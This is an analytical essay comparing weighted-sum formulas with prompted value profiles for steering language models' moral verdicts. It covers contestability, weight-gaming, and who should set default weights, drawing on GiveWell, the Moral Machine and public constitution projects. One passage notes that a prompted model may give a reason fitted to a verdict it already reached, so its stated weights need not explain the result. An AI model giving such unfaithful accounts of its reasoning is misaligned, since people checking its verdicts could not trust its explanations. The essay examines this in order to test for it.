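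The models also tended to follow a user's style preferences over their values when the two conflicted. For example, a preference for a confident tone could outweigh a stated moral view. A designer using a weighted sum can prevent this by leaving style off the list of considerations.

A scoring system also judges relevance before it applies any weights, whereas these models had to do both at once. Separating the two steps could help with long profiles, but the experiment didn't test such a system. Poor relevance scores, such as Kaleido's, would cause a similar failure at an earlier stage.

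The formula gave more accurate control than the prompts in these experiments. With the scores fixed, changing a weight moves the total by exactly the right amount, by arithmetic alone. Prompting exaggerated differences between weights, had uneven effects across values, and lost relevant details.

The advantage isn't evidence that the scores are right, and Kaleido's results show how much their accuracy matters. None of these experiments put the same importance weights into both a formula and a prompt. The newest models tested, such as Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok-4, date from 2025, and later models may follow numerical instructions better. But later models may also produce better scores, as the larger Llama did for response preferences, so they wouldn't necessarily close the gap between the two methods.

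### Matching a population or a person

The best evidence for prompts comes from Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, with an average of 32 human judgments each. For each dilemma, they ran a model once per human judgment and compared the share of model answers and human judgments that called the behaviour acceptable. The best approach without value profiles pooled answers from several models and differed from the human share by an average of 22 percentage points.

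Russo and colleagues' method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, has a model judge a dilemma with a numerical profile of values in its prompt. They first sorted the values in people's explanations into 60 types and counted how often each appeared. They then estimated how common each value was for each topic, using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that sum to 1. For every answer, the method builds a new profile by drawing a few values at random, with common ones more likely to be drawn, and giving them importance scores that also sum to 1, such as autonomy 0.5, honesty 0.3 and care 0.2.

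This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8. On the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, it fell from 31 points to 5. The researchers had taken the value frequencies from comments on the same dilemmas, so they also tested the method on 300 new dilemmas from the same forum, where the gap fell from 24 points to 11. Numbers in a prompt can have a large and useful effect, even if a model doesn't apply them as a formula would.

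The profiles brought no improvement over the earlier approaches when Russo and colleagues used the six moral foundations instead of the 60 values. They conclude that specific values guide a model better than broad categories. The moral questions in Adams and colleagues' experiment used the same six foundations, which may help explain why even the better method reached only 58.9% on them. A formula has the same limitation, since a single weight for care can't distinguish someone who puts child welfare first from someone who puts self-care first.

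The result for evenly divided dilemmas is less impressive than it looks. When 40% to 60% of people approve of an action, a system that ignored values and approved exactly half the time would typically miss the human share by about 5 points. Varied profiles produce varied answers, and that variety alone would close much of the gap on these dilemmas. Variety can't explain the whole result, because the same system would miss by 40 points or more when nearly everyone agreed, and could not have reached an average miss of 8 points.

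More importantly, a system can match a population's approval rate without matching its members' individual judgments. In the earlier group of 100, 55 people approve of the lie and 45 oppose it. If a system returned "acceptable" for all 45 opponents and only 10 of the supporters, it would report the correct 55 approvals but give only 10 people their own verdict. Russo and colleagues built each profile from values that many commenters had mentioned, and didn't test whether it reproduced any individual commenter's judgment.

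Kim and colleagues also built value profiles for 22 demographic groups from a small part of OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions and answers, and asked three models to predict each group's most common answer to the remaining questions. Adding the profile to a prompt that named only the group raised average accuracy from between 51% and 57% to between 56% and 59%. However, naming the group alone did better in 7 of 24 comparisons across the three models and eight kinds of group, such as religion or income.

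Researchers have tested fitted weights on individuals' Moral Machine choices, and prompts with written profiles on individuals' ratings. These studies used different people, questions and measures of success, so we can't tell from them which approach is better.

The evidence so far does not show that either weighting the scores or using a prompt follows a person's values more closely. To compare them fairly, researchers would collect weights from a group of people, give each person's weights to both a formula and a prompt, and check the results against that person's own verdicts on new cases. They would also have to ask some questions twice, to account for people who change their answers.

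### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

The weights shown in a weighted sum are the ones used to calculate it. Nora's total of +0.108 is the sum of four products, and well-being accounts for +0.252 of it. If the system's explanation is that her concern for her friend decided the result, anyone can check that this is true of the calculation.

The guarantee covers only the last step. A language model supplied the scores, and the formula doesn't show how the model arrived at them. Adams and colleagues asked their scorer to write one sentence of reasoning before each score. Writing the reasoning first allows it to influence the score but doesn't prove that it did.

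The HelpSteer2 examples that guided the scorer raise a further doubt, because their reasons were written to fit existing ratings. The researchers had no human explanations, so they told another model how people had rated a response and asked it to complete a sentence such as "The response is very helpful because". Adams and colleagues suggest that people should vet such reasons in future work.

Explanations from a prompted model are harder to trust, because the same model produces both the verdict and the explanation. In *Where Paths Split*, the model had to state its verdict before naming a theory. Human evaluators read 100 outputs from each of two steered models and judged whether the reason fitted the theory the model named. It did in 81% of cases for Llama and 85% for Vicuna, but the model could still have produced a fitting reason to support a verdict it had already given. The study's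 main measures cover only which theory the model names, so they don't show whether changing the weights changed the verdicts.

Russo and colleagues point out that their profiles have the same problem, since a model could keep its original judgment and merely justify it with the values in the prompt. This can't have happened every time, because the profiles changed the share of approving answers. Their method also made the explanations more varied. The models' ten most used values fell from 82% of all the values they mentioned to 51%, compared with 35% for the ten most common values in human explanations. But a model may mention honesty only because the prompt lists it, so the mention doesn't show that honesty affected the verdict.

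One way to test a prompted model is to vary a single weight and see where the verdict changes. With the shared scores and the other two weights at 0.2, the verdict on the lie should reverse when honesty's weight reaches 0.28. If the model gives the same verdict at 0.1 and at 0.5, its claim to have balanced honesty against well-being by the stated weights is false for this case. If the verdict reverses at 0.4, the weights have some effect, but not the effect they have in the formula. A single case can't show whether the model misused the weights or used different scores, so the test would need many cases.

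The results for Llama-2 show why such a test is needed. When the weights were in the prompt, the model named utilitarianism 99% of the time at a requested weight of 80% and 100% of the time at 100%. An explanation that cited the difference between those weights would cite something that had almost no effect on the output. The formula therefore allows a more faithful explanation of how the weights affect the result. But neither approach has been shown to give the real reasons behind the scores or a model's own verdict.

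## Can people check and challenge a verdict produced this way?

A weighted sum uses only a few numbers, so a system can store them all and show them to anyone checking the verdict. For Nora's lie, a full record would contain the case description the model read, the model's name and version, the scores, the rule for combining them, and Nora's weights with the date she set them. The table gives the central part of this record. Its last column shows the contribution at which the verdict would reverse if everything else stayed the same.

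| Consideration | Contribution | Nora's weight | Weight × contribution | Reversal at a contribution of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | -0.72 | 0.2 | -0.144 | None possible |
| Friend's well-being | +0.63 | 0.4 | +0.252 | +0.36 |
| Friend's right to know | -0.30 | 0.2 | -0.060 | -0.84 |
| Loyalty | +0.30 | 0.2 | +0.060 | -0.24 |

The total is +0.108, so the lie is acceptable under Nora's weights. If her friend finds out about the lie and asks to see the record, he can dispute a weight, a score, the list of considerations or the rule.

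### Four grounds for a challenge

The smallest change that would reverse the verdict is moving 0.08 of weight from well-being to honesty. People's answers vary enough from one session to the next that Nora might want to answer the questions about her values again after seeing how small that shift is. Moving weight from loyalty to the right to know would reverse the verdict only after a shift of 0.18, nearly all of loyalty's 0.2. The friend can hardly claim to know Nora's values better than she does, but he can object that her weights shouldn't settle a matter that affects him, and no recalculation will resolve that objection.

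He is in a better position to dispute the scores, especially the one for his own well-being. The system gave it a valence of +0.7. He could argue that the lie did him less good than that, but the verdict would change only if the valence fell below +0.4. Arguing that the lie was more dishonest than the system assumed would not change the verdict, because even with a relevance of 1 and a valence of -1 for honesty, the total would still be positive, at +0.052.

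He might also point out that the list leaves out Nora's promise to be honest with him. If the promise has a contribution of -0.8, it reverses the verdict once it has about 12% of the total weight. Because no contribution can be lower than -1, a missing consideration with less than about 10% of the total weight couldn't reverse the verdict on its own.

Finally, he could reject the rule. A weighted sum lets a large enough benefit make up for any wrong. If the rule instead prohibited every action with a contribution below -0.7, honesty alone would rule out the lie. Recalculation shows that the rule matters here, but choosing between the rules takes a moral argument.

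### What the arithmetic leaves out

The friend can check the sum himself, but the record doesn't show how the model arrived at the scores. To test a score, he can run the model again, try a different model, or change a detail of the case and see whether the score moves in a sensible direction. These tests can show that a score is unstable, but they can't confirm that it's correct.

A missing consideration is harder to notice than a bad score because it doesn't appear in the record. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models find the morally relevant features of a case. Each model listed the features, gave them weights that added up to 100, explained why they mattered and reached a conclusion. Members of the public did the same, and other people then compared pairs of answers without being told to look for any particular feature.

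On standard scenarios from earlier research, raters judged four of the six models better than the public at identifying relevant features. On 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details, no model did significantly better than the public, and three did worse. The lowest-rated model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would win about 41% of comparisons with the public's answers on this question. The human answers had an advantage because the researchers had picked the best of several for each scenario. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

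In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found only one that made models pick out the relevant details from raw information. People affected by a verdict may therefore be the best check on the list of considerations, since they often know facts that the description of the case left out.

### A public index with adjustable weights

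The OECD's *Better Life Index* lets users apply their own weights to the same scores, although it ranks countries instead of judging actions. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Since 2011, its website has scored countries on eleven dimensions of well-being, such as health, housing and safety. The scores come from 24 statistical indicators.

Visitors rate the importance of each dimension from 0 to 10 (originally 0 to 5), and the site divides each rating by the sum of all eleven to get the weights. Someone who gives one dimension a 10 and the others 5 each gets weights of 16.7% and 8.3%. On an earlier page, *What's the Better Life Index?*, the OECD answered "That's up to you!" to the question of which country comes first.

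*What matters the most to people?* (Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto, 2018) analysed weights from about 130,000 responses. Health received the most weight, followed by life satisfaction and education, and civic engagement received the least. Men gave more weight to income than women did, and women gave more to community and work-life balance. But such differences are of little use for predicting any one person's weights. Among about 27,000 responses from 2014, age, gender, region and living conditions in the user's country together explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in each weight. The users were volunteers, mostly men, and the same person could respond more than once.

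Koronakos, Smirlis and colleagues report in *Review and Improvements on OECD Better Life Index* that worldwide average weights ranged from 6.6% for civic engagement to 10.4% for health and life satisfaction, close to the 9.1% that equal weights would give. The rating scale may partly explain this narrow range, since a person who rates health 5 and everything else 4 gives health a weight of only 11.1%.

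Balestra and colleagues warn that users may not realise their ratings are relative. For example, someone who raises every rating from 5 to 10, to show that everything matters a lot, gets the same ranking as before.

The choice of weights affects some comparisons between countries much more than others. Kasparian and Rolland (2012), in *OECD's "Better life index"*, used 2011 data for 34 countries and found that 16 could come first under some set of weights. Twelve could never come first because another country beat them on all eleven dimensions. Across more than 430 million random sets of weights, Canada came first in 47%, Australia in 39% and Sweden in 10%. In 262 of the 528 pairs compared, the same country did better under every set of weights. Only 33 pairs were close to evenly split.

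Outsiders can make these calculations because the OECD publishes its data and explains its method. Kasparian and Rolland used this openness to challenge more than the weights:

- They objected that the environment score used only one measure of air pollution.
- They criticised the scaling of each indicator from the worst country to the best, which can exaggerate small differences. Mexico scored 0 for leisure time because of a gap of only two hours a week with the best countries.
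- They noted that a weighted average lets countries with very uneven scores rank highly, and suggested studying other rules, such as one that favors balanced countries.

A visitor to the site can change only the weights. Still, a critic can look up the published statistics behind most of the scores, which isn't possible for a language model's honesty score.

### Arguments with editable strengths

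Some language-model systems let users edit the model's assessments as well. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built one that judges whether factual claims are true. In its simplest version, the model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 1. The claim also has a starting strength, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own confidence in it. If the supporting argument is stronger, the system calculates:

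final strength = start + (1 - start) × (support - attack)

If the attacking argument is stronger, the formula is:

final strength = start - start × (attack - support)

The system labels a claim true if its final strength is above 0.5. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporting argument had a strength of 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75, which implies a starting strength of about 0.71. The supporting argument's strength would have to fall to about 0.4 to change the label.

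In another example, the system wrongly labelled a claim false because a fallacious argument against it had a strength of 0.9. Lowering that strength to 0.5 changed the label to true.

Freedman and colleagues proved that strengthening or adding an argument in favor of a claim never lowers the claim's final strength. A user who corrects a model through a prompt has no such guarantee. In a weighted sum, raising a score never lowers the total, but adding a supporting consideration can lower it. If Nora adds one with a contribution of +0.05 and gives it 30% of the total weight, her total falls from +0.108 to about +0.09, because the other considerations lose weight. But the verdict can't reverse, since both the old total and the new contribution are positive.

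The researchers tested the system on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The table shows the accuracy of two OpenAI models with one argument on each side.

| Claims | Model | Direct answer | Confidence rating only | Arguments, starting from the model's confidence | Arguments, neutral start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| Strategic reasoning | GPT-4o mini | 77% | 74% | 74% | 66% |
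| Medical | GPT-4o mini | 74% | 71% | 71% | 62% |
| Medical | GPT-4o | 85% | 82% | 83% | 74% |

When the calculation started from a neutral value, only the arguments determined the label, and accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than when it started from the model's confidence. Starting from that confidence was about as accurate as asking the model for a confidence rating and using no arguments. Much of the system's accuracy therefore seems to come from the starting number, which no argument supports. Someone who wants to contest a label should examine that number as well as the arguments.

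Freedman and colleagues had not yet tested the system with users. Balestra and colleagues studied which weights people chose, but not whether people understood those weights. The raters in Kilov and colleagues' experiments assessed weights in moral cases, but only to decide which of two answers was better. None of these studies shows whether people understand the weights behind a moral verdict, or change their minds when they see those weights. Researchers could test this directly by showing people a record like Nora's, asking them to predict the effect of changing a weight, and comparing their verdicts before and after seeing the record.

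### Choosing weights to get the desired verdict

Users who can see how each weight affects the total can also choose weights that produce the verdict they want. Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), in *Rank-optimal weighting*, automated this for the Better Life Index. Their method finds the weights that rank a chosen country as high as possible, and on 2014 data it could put 19 of 36 countries first. Many countries reached their best rank with weights that favored their strengths and ignored many other dimensions.

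People judging their own conduct can do the same. The person who gives honesty double weight could make the lie acceptable by moving slightly more than 0.12 of weight from honesty to well-being.

Visitors to the Better Life Index don't seem to have weighted its dimensions in their own countries' favor. Balestra and colleagues found that civic engagement was the only dimension people gave more weight when their country scored well on it. People gave more weight to income, community and work-life balance when their country scored worse on them.

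In a smaller group of about 4,000 users, people tended to give more weight to the parts of life they were personally satisfied with. This may be because they wanted their own lives to look good, or because they had done better at what they cared about. Most visitors had little at stake in the ranking, unlike someone who wants to justify a lie.

One safeguard is to fix the weights before the person sees the case. A person who has lowered honesty's weight to excuse her own lie must then accept the same weight when a friend lies to her. But people can learn about their values from a hard case. If someone is sure that a lie is right and her weights produce the opposite verdict, the weights may be wrong, and locking them would preserve the mistake. The system could let her change them for future cases only, and show her which of her past verdicts the new weights would have reversed.

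Logging changes is less restrictive. If Nora doubled the weight of well-being a minute after receiving a verdict she didn't like, her friend could see the change in the log and ask her why. Her friend couldn't tell from the log whether she had changed her mind or was making an excuse. Logging is also easy to evade, because anyone who has the scores can try out weights elsewhere and enter only the final set. To prevent this, the system would have to collect the weights before it released the scores.

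Another safeguard is to report what share of the possible sets of weights supports the result. Of the 16 countries that could come first in Kasparian and Rolland's analysis, 13 together did so under only about 4% of the sets. Japan came first under fewer than one set in 10,000, so anyone who presented it as the best country would have to defend very unusual priorities. When the researchers allowed only whole-number ratings from 0 to 5, Japan ranked 12th at best.

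Unusual weights can be sincere, so a narrow range is a reason to ask for an explanation. This safeguard would hardly help with the lie, because 47% of all possible profiles approve of it. Weights chosen to excuse the lie could look ordinary, and a reader would learn more from the date Nora set them than from the weights themselves.

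## Whose weights should be the default?

Safeguards against convenient weights matter only for people who choose their own weights. Many users never will, so the system needs *default weights* to give them a verdict.

People tend to keep defaults. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% ended up as donors when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they were donors unless they opted out. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies and found a substantial average effect, although its size varied widely. People seem to keep default software settings too. The usability researcher Jared Spool collected settings files from several hundred Microsoft Word users and reported that fewer than 5% had changed anything.

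None of this evidence concerns moral weights. People may care more about their values than about a toolbar, but setting weights also takes more thought than ticking a box, so a designer should expect most users to keep the default.

A system without explicit weights still has a default. A formula with no weights counts every consideration equally. In Russo and colleagues' study, a few values dominated the explanations of language models that were given no profile, so such models still apply some priorities.

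### Equal weights

A designer who knows nothing about a user's values seems to have no reason to put honesty above loyalty. Equal weights need no survey, and no interest group can lobby to change them. They also predict well when the considerations point the same way.

But they are equal only between the items on a list, and somebody wrote the list. With four considerations at 0.25 each, the lie to the friend has a total of -0.0225 and is narrowly unacceptable. Suppose the designers split the friend's well-being into "the friend's happiness" and "the friend's self-confidence" and give both the original scores. Each of the five considerations now has a weight of 0.2:

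0.2 × (-0.72 + 0.63 + 0.63 - 0.30 + 0.30) = +0.108

If the designers split well-being into two values, the lie becomes acceptable. The total equals Nora's, because the two halves together have the 0.4 weight she gave well-being. If the designers split honesty instead, the total is -0.162, the same as for the person who counts honesty double. In both cases the designers have doubled one value's share without anyone deciding that it matters more.

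Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Collective Constitutional AI*, when they collected principles for a chatbot from the public. They merged similar statements by hand so that an idea wouldn't gain influence just because several people had submitted it. (The AI company Anthropic's own list of principles, which they used for comparison, contained the word "harmless" six times.) Merging also takes judgment. The woman with a religious duty never to speak falsely would object if a designer merged that duty with honesty.

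Giving equal weights to groups of considerations doesn't solve the problem either. If honesty and the right to know form one group, and well-being and loyalty are each their own group, each group gets a third of the weight. The total is then +0.14, and the lie is acceptable again. Equal weights can be a reasonable default, but the designers should publish their reasons for grouping the considerations as they did.

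### The developer's choice

Developers can choose unequal weights deliberately. They know what their scales mean, they can test a default on thousands of cases before release, and users know whom to blame for it. They can also consider effects that no single user sees. When OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) project turned public feedback into proposals, the company's reviewers considered whether a permissive rule could allow mass manipulation, which participants had no reason to think about because they had looked at one prompt at a time.

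The large AI companies already set default priorities for their models, though they express them in words instead of numerical weights. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains some fixed rules and some defaults that users or developers can override. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model, Claude, and offers heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values. These documents show what a company puts first, but readers can't use them to calculate how much kindness would make up for a given amount of dishonesty.

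Anthropic also hopes that people "across ethical traditions" would recognise Claude's ethics as sensible and open-minded, in a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. This is an attractive aim for a default, which has to serve strangers. But it gives less guidance when the traditions disagree, which is also when the weights are most likely to affect the verdict.

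The main objection concerns who takes part in setting the default. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, distinguishes open licensing, which lets anyone read and reuse a document, from open governance, which lets the people affected help write it and hold its writers to account. Anthropic published its constitution, but it picked the experts it consulted and decided which values matter most. Belshaw considers this especially important because Anthropic is working with the UK government on an assistant for public services. Someone who dislikes a commercial chatbot's priorities can switch to another, but people who need a government service may have no alternative.

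### What GiveWell learned from asking staff, recipients and donors

Another option is to ask experts, who have thought about the trade-offs and are less likely to misunderstand the question. But expertise about facts doesn't automatically extend to values. In the Denver dispute, ballistics experts rated the bullets, and policymakers were responsible for the weights.

GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, has tried several sources for its defaults. It compares programs that save lives with programs that raise incomes, so it needs a common unit, and it assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. Its staff once supplied the other values (GiveWell, 2025), which by early 2019 were 48 for preventing a child's death and 85 for preventing an adult's. Staff knew the subject well, but they had little insight into the lives of the people the programs serve, and the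 weights shifted as employees joined and left.

In 2019 GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents valued preventing deaths more highly relative to income than GiveWell's staff did, and they valued young children's lives more highly than adults'. In response, GiveWell set the value of a young child's life and an adult's life at 100 each, which roughly doubled the weight on a child's life.

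The survey was too coarse to separate, for example, newborns from one-year-olds. So in 2020 GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages, and combined the answers with two other sources. GiveWell (2020) gives the shares as:

- 60% for the donors' answers
- 30% for years of life lost, a standard health measure based on how long the person would otherwise have lived
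- 10% for the weights of one staff member, whose views were close to the staff median

These shares determine only how deaths at different ages compare with each other. The balance between deaths and income stayed at roughly 100 to 1, as it had been after the survey in Ghana and Kenya.

The 30% share was partly a stand-in for that survey. GiveWell thought the survey's results by age were too erratic to use directly, since they put seven- and eight-year-olds far above six- and nine-year-olds. The people most affected influenced the balance between deaths and income, but their answers about specific ages weren't included in the combined figures.

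GiveWell gave the donors the largest share mainly because it found their answers the most plausible. GiveWell's own judgment therefore still shaped the default, since it determined how much each group's judgment counted. Its objections to relying on staff also apply to the donors, who were a small group, mostly men, with limited knowledge of recipients' lives. Donors have a different kind of claim, since they are spending their own money and should know what they are paying for. Recipients have a claim because they live with the results, although Vaccha's *Beneficiary preferences* questions what would justify adopting their weights.

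The choice of default weights affects which programs get money. GiveWell gives a simplified example in which a life-saving program is 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers and a program to raise incomes is 6 times as cost-effective. If the value of consumption doubles, the income program's figure rises to 12. The life-saving program's figure also rises to 12, because healthier children tend to earn more later. The two programs are then tied, so doubling the value of consumption is the reversal point between them.

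Other experts use different weights. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, puts 25% more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell does, according to its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025). The two organisations agree closely on how cost-effective GiveWell's own grants are, so agreement about the evidence hasn't led them to the same weights.

GiveWell now values preventing a death at 84 for a newborn, 134 for a child aged five to nine, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. It calls this approach unsatisfactory and lacking a clear rationale. It also no longer relies on a single default for every decision. In June 2025, GiveWell announced a lower funding threshold for programs that raise incomes, to suit a donor who gives income gains twice the weight that GiveWell normally does. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* also points donors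 to a tool that recalculates the results with their own weights.

GiveWell wrote that, ideally, the people its programs affect would drive the weights. Its *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* describes a grant of about $299,000 to test better ways of asking them about their preferences.

The difficulty is that many people won't trade lives for cash. In the 2019 survey, 38% always chose to save children's lives, even against cash transfers of up to $10 million. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports a similar pattern in 2025, when about a quarter of a Kenyan sample said that no number of cash transfers would change their choice. Methods designed to make the answers more realistic didn't make them more consistent. IDinsight can't tell whether such people hold a firm moral conviction or just refuse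 to engage with the hypothetical choice. If it is a conviction, a ranking that puts life first describes it better than any weight.

### Averaging weights or counting verdicts

Once a designer has decided whom to ask, they still have to combine the answers into one default. The method matters a lot when some people refuse every trade between lives and income. If a refusal means that a life is worth infinitely more than income, a single refusal makes the average infinite. The median, the middle value when the answers are in order, stays finite as long as fewer than half of the people refuse.

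Averaging and voting can also disagree when the answers are ordinary, as they did for the earlier group of 100, and the median can match either result. Suppose three people consider the lie, and all three give the right to know and loyalty weights of 0.2. They give honesty 0.20, 0.20 and 0.55, and well-being gets the rest. The first two people have totals of +0.108 and approve, while the third has a total of -0.3645 and opposes. The majority approves, but the average total is -0.0495, which opposes the lie.

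| Method | Honesty's weight | Total | Verdict on the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the weights | 0.317 | -0.0495 | Unacceptable |
| Take the median weight | 0.20 | +0.108 | Acceptable |
| Vote on the verdict | None needed | None | Acceptable, by 2 to 1 |

Each person's weights sum to 1, so the third person's weight of 0.55 shows only how large a share of her concerns honesty makes up. She may not care more about the lie than the other two do. A supporter of averaging therefore can't use the weight alone to argue that she feels more strongly about honesty and that a fair method should reflect this.

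Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If her real weight for honesty were 0.40, the average would be 0.267 and the lie would be acceptable under the default. She could reverse that result by claiming 0.55. She would gain nothing by exaggerating if the default were the median, since any answer above 0.20 leaves the median unchanged.

When only one weight varies, as in this example, the median always agrees with the majority. When several weights vary, taking the median of each can produce a default that rejects an action everyone accepts. Suppose three other people each give 0.4 to the same opposing consideration and 0.6 to a different supporting one. If all the contributions are equally strong, all three people approve. But each supporting consideration gets a weight of 0 from two of the three people, so its median weight is 0, and the median profile contains only the opposing consideration.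 Averaging the weights can't cause this problem, because if every profile supports an action, their average does too.

Voting on each case avoids both problems, but it produces no set of weights to publish or inspect. Each vote also requires either everyone's profile or everyone's attention.

### Surveys of whole populations

The Moral Machine, a survey about self-driving cars, is the largest attempt to collect moral preferences from the public. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Worldwide, respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

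The strength of these preferences varied between countries, which fell into three broad clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia. People in a southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. Respondents from countries with weaker institutions were more lenient toward pedestrians who crossed illegally. Most of these differences are matters of degree, so they can be represented by different weights.

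A designer could use these results to set one global default or a separate default for each country. A global default treats users alike wherever they live, but it mostly reflects whoever answered the survey. National defaults match each community's values more closely, but the verdict would change when a traveller crossed a border, and a country's average describes few of its people. Someone who disagrees with most people in their country might be worse off with a national default than with a global one.

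Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used data from 1.3 million Moral Machine respondents to build a system that decides new cases. The system learns a set of weights for each respondent from that person's choices, then averages everyone's weights into a single model of the group. For a new dilemma, this model predicts how the group would rank the options, and a voting rule picks the winner.

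The averaging in the second stage carries the risk shown by the example of the three people and the lie, so the researchers compared the averaged model's choices with the results of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed about 98% of the time with two options and 95% with ten, so averaging seldom changed the outcome for this population. The result could differ in a population divided into camps of unequal strength, and even a 2% disagreement rate would affect many cases in a widely used system. The researchers presented their work only as a proof of concept.

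Whether such a survey should have any authority is a separate matter. The respondents were volunteers with internet access, and young, educated men were overrepresented. Reweighting the sample could correct for that, but not for the survey's use of forced choices between, for example, an old man and a young one. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020), participants could say that the car should ignore such differences, and most did. A weight inferred from forced choices may therefore reflect a preference that people would rather not apply.

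Even a perfect survey only measures what people prefer, and a majority can prefer something unfair. Moral Machine respondents tended to spare people of high social status over homeless people. Awad and colleagues compared their results with rules that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which forbid choosing between victims by personal features such as age. A designer who followed the survey would break those rules. Defenders of surveys can reply that they only want public views to inform the default, and that officials who ignore those views may produce rules the public won't accept. This is a good reason to consult the results, but not to adopt them as the default without review.

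Other research suggests that differences between countries are smaller than the Moral Machine implies. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures*, compared how people in more than 50 countries rated the importance of Schwartz's ten values. The order was broadly similar nearly everywhere, with benevolence, self-direction and universalism at the top and power, tradition and stimulation at the bottom.

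The two findings are compatible because people can rank values in the same order and still trade them off at different rates. The studies also used different questions. Moral Machine participants faced harsh choices between lives, while Schwartz and Bardi asked people about guiding principles in life. Ranking values correctly is often enough to choose well, so a shared ranking could support a modest global default.

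It wouldn't settle whether to lie, though. Most of the world puts benevolence first, but in Schwartz's questionnaire benevolence includes being honest, loyal and helpful to the people close to you, so it counts both for and against lying.

### Letting the public write the rules

Deliberation, unlike a survey, gives people a chance to hear other views and change their minds before they state their preferences. After seeing how much people's answers depended on the wording of the questions, IDinsight recommended that researchers try deliberation. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair procedure.

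Their own project, a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot on an online platform. Participants could also add their own rules. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes but didn't discuss the statements with each other, so the process was closer to a vote than to a citizens' assembly.

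To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants by how similarly they voted, which produced two groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it, which gives a dissenting minority something close to a veto. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and the other has 20%. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 82% support overall, but its score is 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285. The lowest score among the chosen statements was about 0.72, so this one would not have been chosen.

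The finished list contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. About half of the ideas overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its list.

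OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and had each person rank four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. A separate model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

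The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. The participants also had to read English, and OpenAI chose the prompts.

In both projects the company kept control of the result. OpenAI adopted some proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest, and it didn't check the final wording with the participants. It also made its highest-level rules harder to change than its ordinary defaults. Huang and colleagues decided which statements were relevant and how many to keep.

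Neither project produced weights. Participants in the first voted on each statement separately, so someone could support both honesty and kindness without saying what to do when they conflict. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged answers without weighing one principle against another. To set default weights, a public process would have to ask about trade-offs directly, for example with swing weighting, and the answers would probably be more divided than in these projects.

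Both projects also looked for common ground, which is a good basis for a default because rules that nearly everyone accepts can apply to everyone, and users can decide contested matters for themselves. OpenAI writes that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future work could define several for different perspectives. The system would then need a way to assign each user to one, and a wrong assignment could serve the user worse than a general default.

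### Asking first

The remaining option is to have no default and ask each user. The organ donation experiment gives some support for this. When participants had to choose and neither answer was preselected, 79% agreed to be donors, close to the 82% under the opt-out default and far from the 42% under the opt-in default. The opt-in default apparently did not match what many people wanted, and asking them one question was enough to show this.

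Answering one question about organ donation is easier than setting weights for eight considerations. Users in a hurry will click through a long questionnaire without moving the sliders, so the starting positions become the default. Some systems also have to act before they can ask anyone, or have to serve several people at once.

Alternatively, the system can show how the verdict changes with the weights. For the lie, it could tell users the weight on honesty at which the verdict reverses. This hides nothing, but it leaves the decision to someone who may have come for advice. GiveWell began similarly. In 2008 it preferred to leave major judgment calls to donors and planned to find the best charities under several definitions of value. It later adopted a single set of weights so that it could compare programs, and its tool and second threshold now give donors back some of that choice.

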